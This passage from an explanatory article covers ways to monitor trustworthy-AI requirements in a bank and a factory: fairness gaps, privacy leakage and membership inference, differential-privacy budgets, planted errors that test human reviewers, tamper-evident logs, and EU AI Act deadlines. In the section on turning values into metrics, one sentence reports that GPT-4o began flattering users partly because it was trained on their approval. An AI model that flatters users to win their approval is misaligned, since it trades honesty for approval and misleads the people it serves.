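
Neither the bank nor the auditor can work out anyone's group from the part it holds. But the result covers only people who agree to participate, and it may understate the gap if those who expect discrimination are the least willing to do so.

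The European Union's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

### Privacy leaks

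A privacy failure can leave every ordinary output metric unchanged. Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot for a sample completed loan form, and the model reproduces a real customer's form from its training data. The answer is fluent and relevant, and the user gives it a thumbs-up. Models tend to assign high probabilities to text they have memorised, so a monitor that flags low confidence would miss this failure.

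A model can also leak information without reproducing any text. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, which could reveal that the person was a patient at a certain clinic. These attacks often exploit models' higher confidence on records they were trained on. A developer can measure the risk by comparing the model's confidence on training records with its confidence on similar new ones. If confidence exceeds 0.95 for 60% of the training records and 40% of the new ones, an attacker who uses that threshold to pick out training records from an equal mix will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

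In their review, Naveed and colleagues found only one study that used a membership risk score and two others that used machine learning to look for privacy attacks in the inputs. They attribute the scarcity of such studies to developers taking most privacy measures at design time.

At run time, software can search the outputs for patterns such as card numbers. Engineers can also plant an invented customer with a unique account number in the training data. If that number appears in an answer, the model has leaked training data, but even if it never appears, the model may have memorised real records, especially any that occur many times in the data.

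### A privacy budget as a gauge

Differential privacy limits leakage in advance. During training, software restricts how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. The guarantee compares training with and without a given record. For any set of possible results R,

P(R with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(R without the record) + δ

The privacy loss ε should be small, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions to the limit that ε sets. If δ is zero, including someone's record can make any result at most about 1.105 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1.

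Every further use of the same data adds to the privacy loss, and the simplest way to track the total is to add up the values of ε. If a team sets a total budget of 1 and each monthly retraining uses 0.1, the budget runs out after ten months. Software can display the running total, warn the team at 0.8 and block any training that would push the total above 1. More refined accounting methods often give a lower total for the same training.

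This gauge calculates a limit on privacy loss from the training settings, rather than measuring something in the outside world as a pressure sensor does. If a bug prevents the noise from reaching the model, the gauge shows the same value even though the protection is gone. It also does not cover copies of the data in prompts, logs and search indexes. If the limit applies to single records, the privacy loss for a customer with ten records could be ten times the displayed value. People also have to decide how large the privacy budget should be.

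Noise added to protect privacy can hide unfairness because it makes fairness figures less reliable, as *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* warns. With ε at 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a published count. For a group of 100 applicants, that is about 14 percentage points of the approval rate, far more than the 5-point gap, but for 1,250 applicants it is only about one point.

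### Testing human oversight

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of human involvement. A human in the loop can intervene in individual decisions, like a physician who reviews a suggested diagnosis. A human on the loop mainly watches the system, like a remote operator who takes over an automated vehicle only in an emergency.

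The obvious metric for human oversight is the override rate, the share of a model's recommendations that the human reviewer changes. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 recommendations a week and changes 40 of them, an override rate of 4%. If the rate later falls to 1%, the model may have improved, or the employee may have begun to accept recommendations without reading them. A rise is just as ambiguous, because the model may have got worse or the employee may have stopped trusting it.

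Planted test cases, like the scans with known errors in the hospital example, can distinguish between these explanations. The bank inserts applications where it knows the model's recommendation is wrong and counts how many the employee corrects. Airport security services similarly project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. If the employee corrects 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%.

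The bank should also check how often the employee overrides correct recommendations, since someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. Software has to remove the planted cases before they lead to real loans or refusals. The results may be too favourable if employees recognise the planted cases, or if frequent tests make them more alert than usual.

De Santis and Esposito, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, suggest other metrics for the AI Act's rules on oversight, including whether an override is available and how long an intervention takes. A factory can test these with a drill, as it tests an emergency stop. Drills are especially useful for a human on the loop, who may go for months without a real reason to intervene. However, the paper summarises the Act as requiring intervention to be both possible and meaningful. A working button shows that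 intervention is possible, but not that employees know when to press it or would dare to on a busy day.

### Logs, explanations and audits

To hold someone accountable for a decision, an organisation has to know what happened. A useful log entry for a loan decision contains the input, the model version, the threshold, the output, the time and the name of anyone who reviewed it. Log completeness is the share of decisions with a full entry. The total number of decisions has to come from a source other than the log, because decisions that were never logged can't be counted from it. For example, if the payment system recorded 10,000 decisions and the log has 9,990 full entries, completeness is 99.9%. The ten decisions without a full entry could still be the ones that led to complaints.

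Software can also make tampering visible by storing in each log entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match, as long as a copy of the latest hash exists elsewhere. This reveals later changes but does not prove that the original entries were true.

An audit tests whether the log is good enough to explain a decision. An auditor can pick past decisions at random, run the stored inputs through the recorded model version, and check whether the results match. If they match for all 59 decisions in a sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all decisions cannot be reproduced. The auditor also needs to ask who had the authority to change the outcome and what happened when a customer appealed, because even a complete log may not include this information.

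For transparency, the studies reviewed by Naveed and colleagues most often used SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. A monitor can raise an alarm if, for example, the average contribution of an applicant's postcode to refusals rises from 5% to 20%. De Santis and Esposito also propose measuring what share of outputs have such explanations. Neither metric measures whether applicants can understand an explanation or use it to challenge the decision.

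### When the organisation doesn't respond

In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) surveyed or interviewed 34 people who work on AI products. Half reported that their team had found a problem with fairness, privacy, transparency or security and not fixed it. Of the twelve people who answered a question about the obstacles, seven said a solution would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse. None said that nobody knew how to solve the problem.

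The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the true share of unfixed problems could be quite different. Still, the answers suggest that better detection would not be enough. Participants rated a tool for monitoring a model after release as the most helpful for dealing with such problems. An organisation that installs such a tool should also track how many alarms remain open and for how long.

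*AI_TAF* tries to assess the organisation directly. A risk manager rates statements about a team's ethics, technical skill, resilience and other qualities, and software combines the ratings into a weighted score, which the framework describes as heuristic. The score can prompt useful discussion about weak teams, but nobody has yet shown that low scores predict failures, so it would be a poor basis for an alarm.

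The next table summarises what software can observe for each requirement and which parts of the work need people.

| Requirement | What software can observe at run time | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Approval rates by group, if the groups are known; error rates once outcomes arrive | Choosing the groups and the metric; deciding whether a gap is justified |
| Privacy | Card numbers or planted records in outputs; suspicious series of queries; the privacy budget spent | Testing each version with attacks; deciding which information is sensitive |
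| Human oversight | Override rate; time per decision; responses to planted errors | Preparing the planted cases; judging whether reviewers have enough time, training and authority |
| Accountability | Log completeness; broken hashes; alarms that remain open | Reconstructing decisions; assigning responsibility; handling appeals |
| Transparency | Share of decisions with an explanation; changes in the contribution of each input | Testing whether the people affected understand the explanations |
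| Data governance | Missing values; records kept past their deletion date | Checking consent and whether the data represent the people affected |
| Environmental well-being | Energy use and estimated emissions | Deciding whether the benefits justify them |
| Societal well-being and users' values | Complaints and usage figures | Interviews and consultation with workers, customers and others affected |

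### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes several of these requirements legal duties for high-risk systems, including logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). The Omnibus regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties, but the underlying obligations have not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

| Duty | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, human oversight and related requirements | Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
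| Logging, human oversight and related requirements | Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Products covered by Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2026 |

The first two dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension if technical standards are late. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change.

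The date in the last row comes from a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the monitoring duties are elsewhere in the Act. It is less clear how much those duties require of companies today, because the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk.

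Much of this may not apply directly to factories. The regulation states that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function, so the camera station would probably not be high-risk as a safety component. The regulation also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where sector-specific law applies instead of most of the Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes this move to possible overlaps between the two sets of rules. Machinery law is due to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which include logging and oversight, so a component that controls robots around people may face similar duties later.

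De Santis and Esposito point out that the Act sets no numerical limits for these requirements. A bank therefore has to decide what approval gap or override rate should trigger an investigation. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published guidance on building a monitoring plan. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the guidance describes software that captures indicators, logs them and raises automatic alerts, as well as regular evaluations and training for the people in charge.

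Authorities that protect fundamental rights can also use the resulting records. Under the amended Article 77, they can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. An equality body could then examine a pattern that no single applicant could detect.

### Turning values into metrics

The main argument for metrics is that people easily neglect a value they don't measure. Nobody at the bank would notice a 5-point approval gap by reading individual files, and a manager choosing between a measured loss of accuracy and an unmeasured loss of fairness will probably protect accuracy. A metric also gives a regulator or a dissatisfied customer something to check.

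Critics object that people may pursue the metric instead of the value it is meant to measure. Suppose the bank approves 30% of 1,000 applicants from group A and 25% of 1,000 from group B, and its managers must close the gap. They could advise 200 weak applicants from group B not to apply. The bank would then approve 250 of 800, or 31%, and the gap would disappear without any additional loans. Employees who must reach an override rate of 3% can change a few recommendations at random, and a reviewer can write "checked" in every required log field. This can also happen without anyone intending to cheat, as when GPT-4o began to flatter users partly because it was trained on their approval.

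Another risk is that organisations will monitor whatever is easiest to compute. Kowald and colleagues write that technical requirements such as robustness may rely on established metrics, while human-centred ones often need assessments that consider ethical, legal and cultural factors. A dashboard with twenty charts on accuracy and one on fairness could give the impression that fairness is a minor or solved problem.

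These objections apply more strongly to using a metric as a target than to using it as an alarm. A 5-point gap is a good reason to examine the bank's decisions, but a gap of zero is weak evidence that they are fair. The bank can reduce the temptation to manipulate the figure by also tracking the number of applications from each group, which would have exposed the 200 missing applicants. An auditor from outside the lending department should choose which files to audit and also speak to people who considered applying but decided not to.
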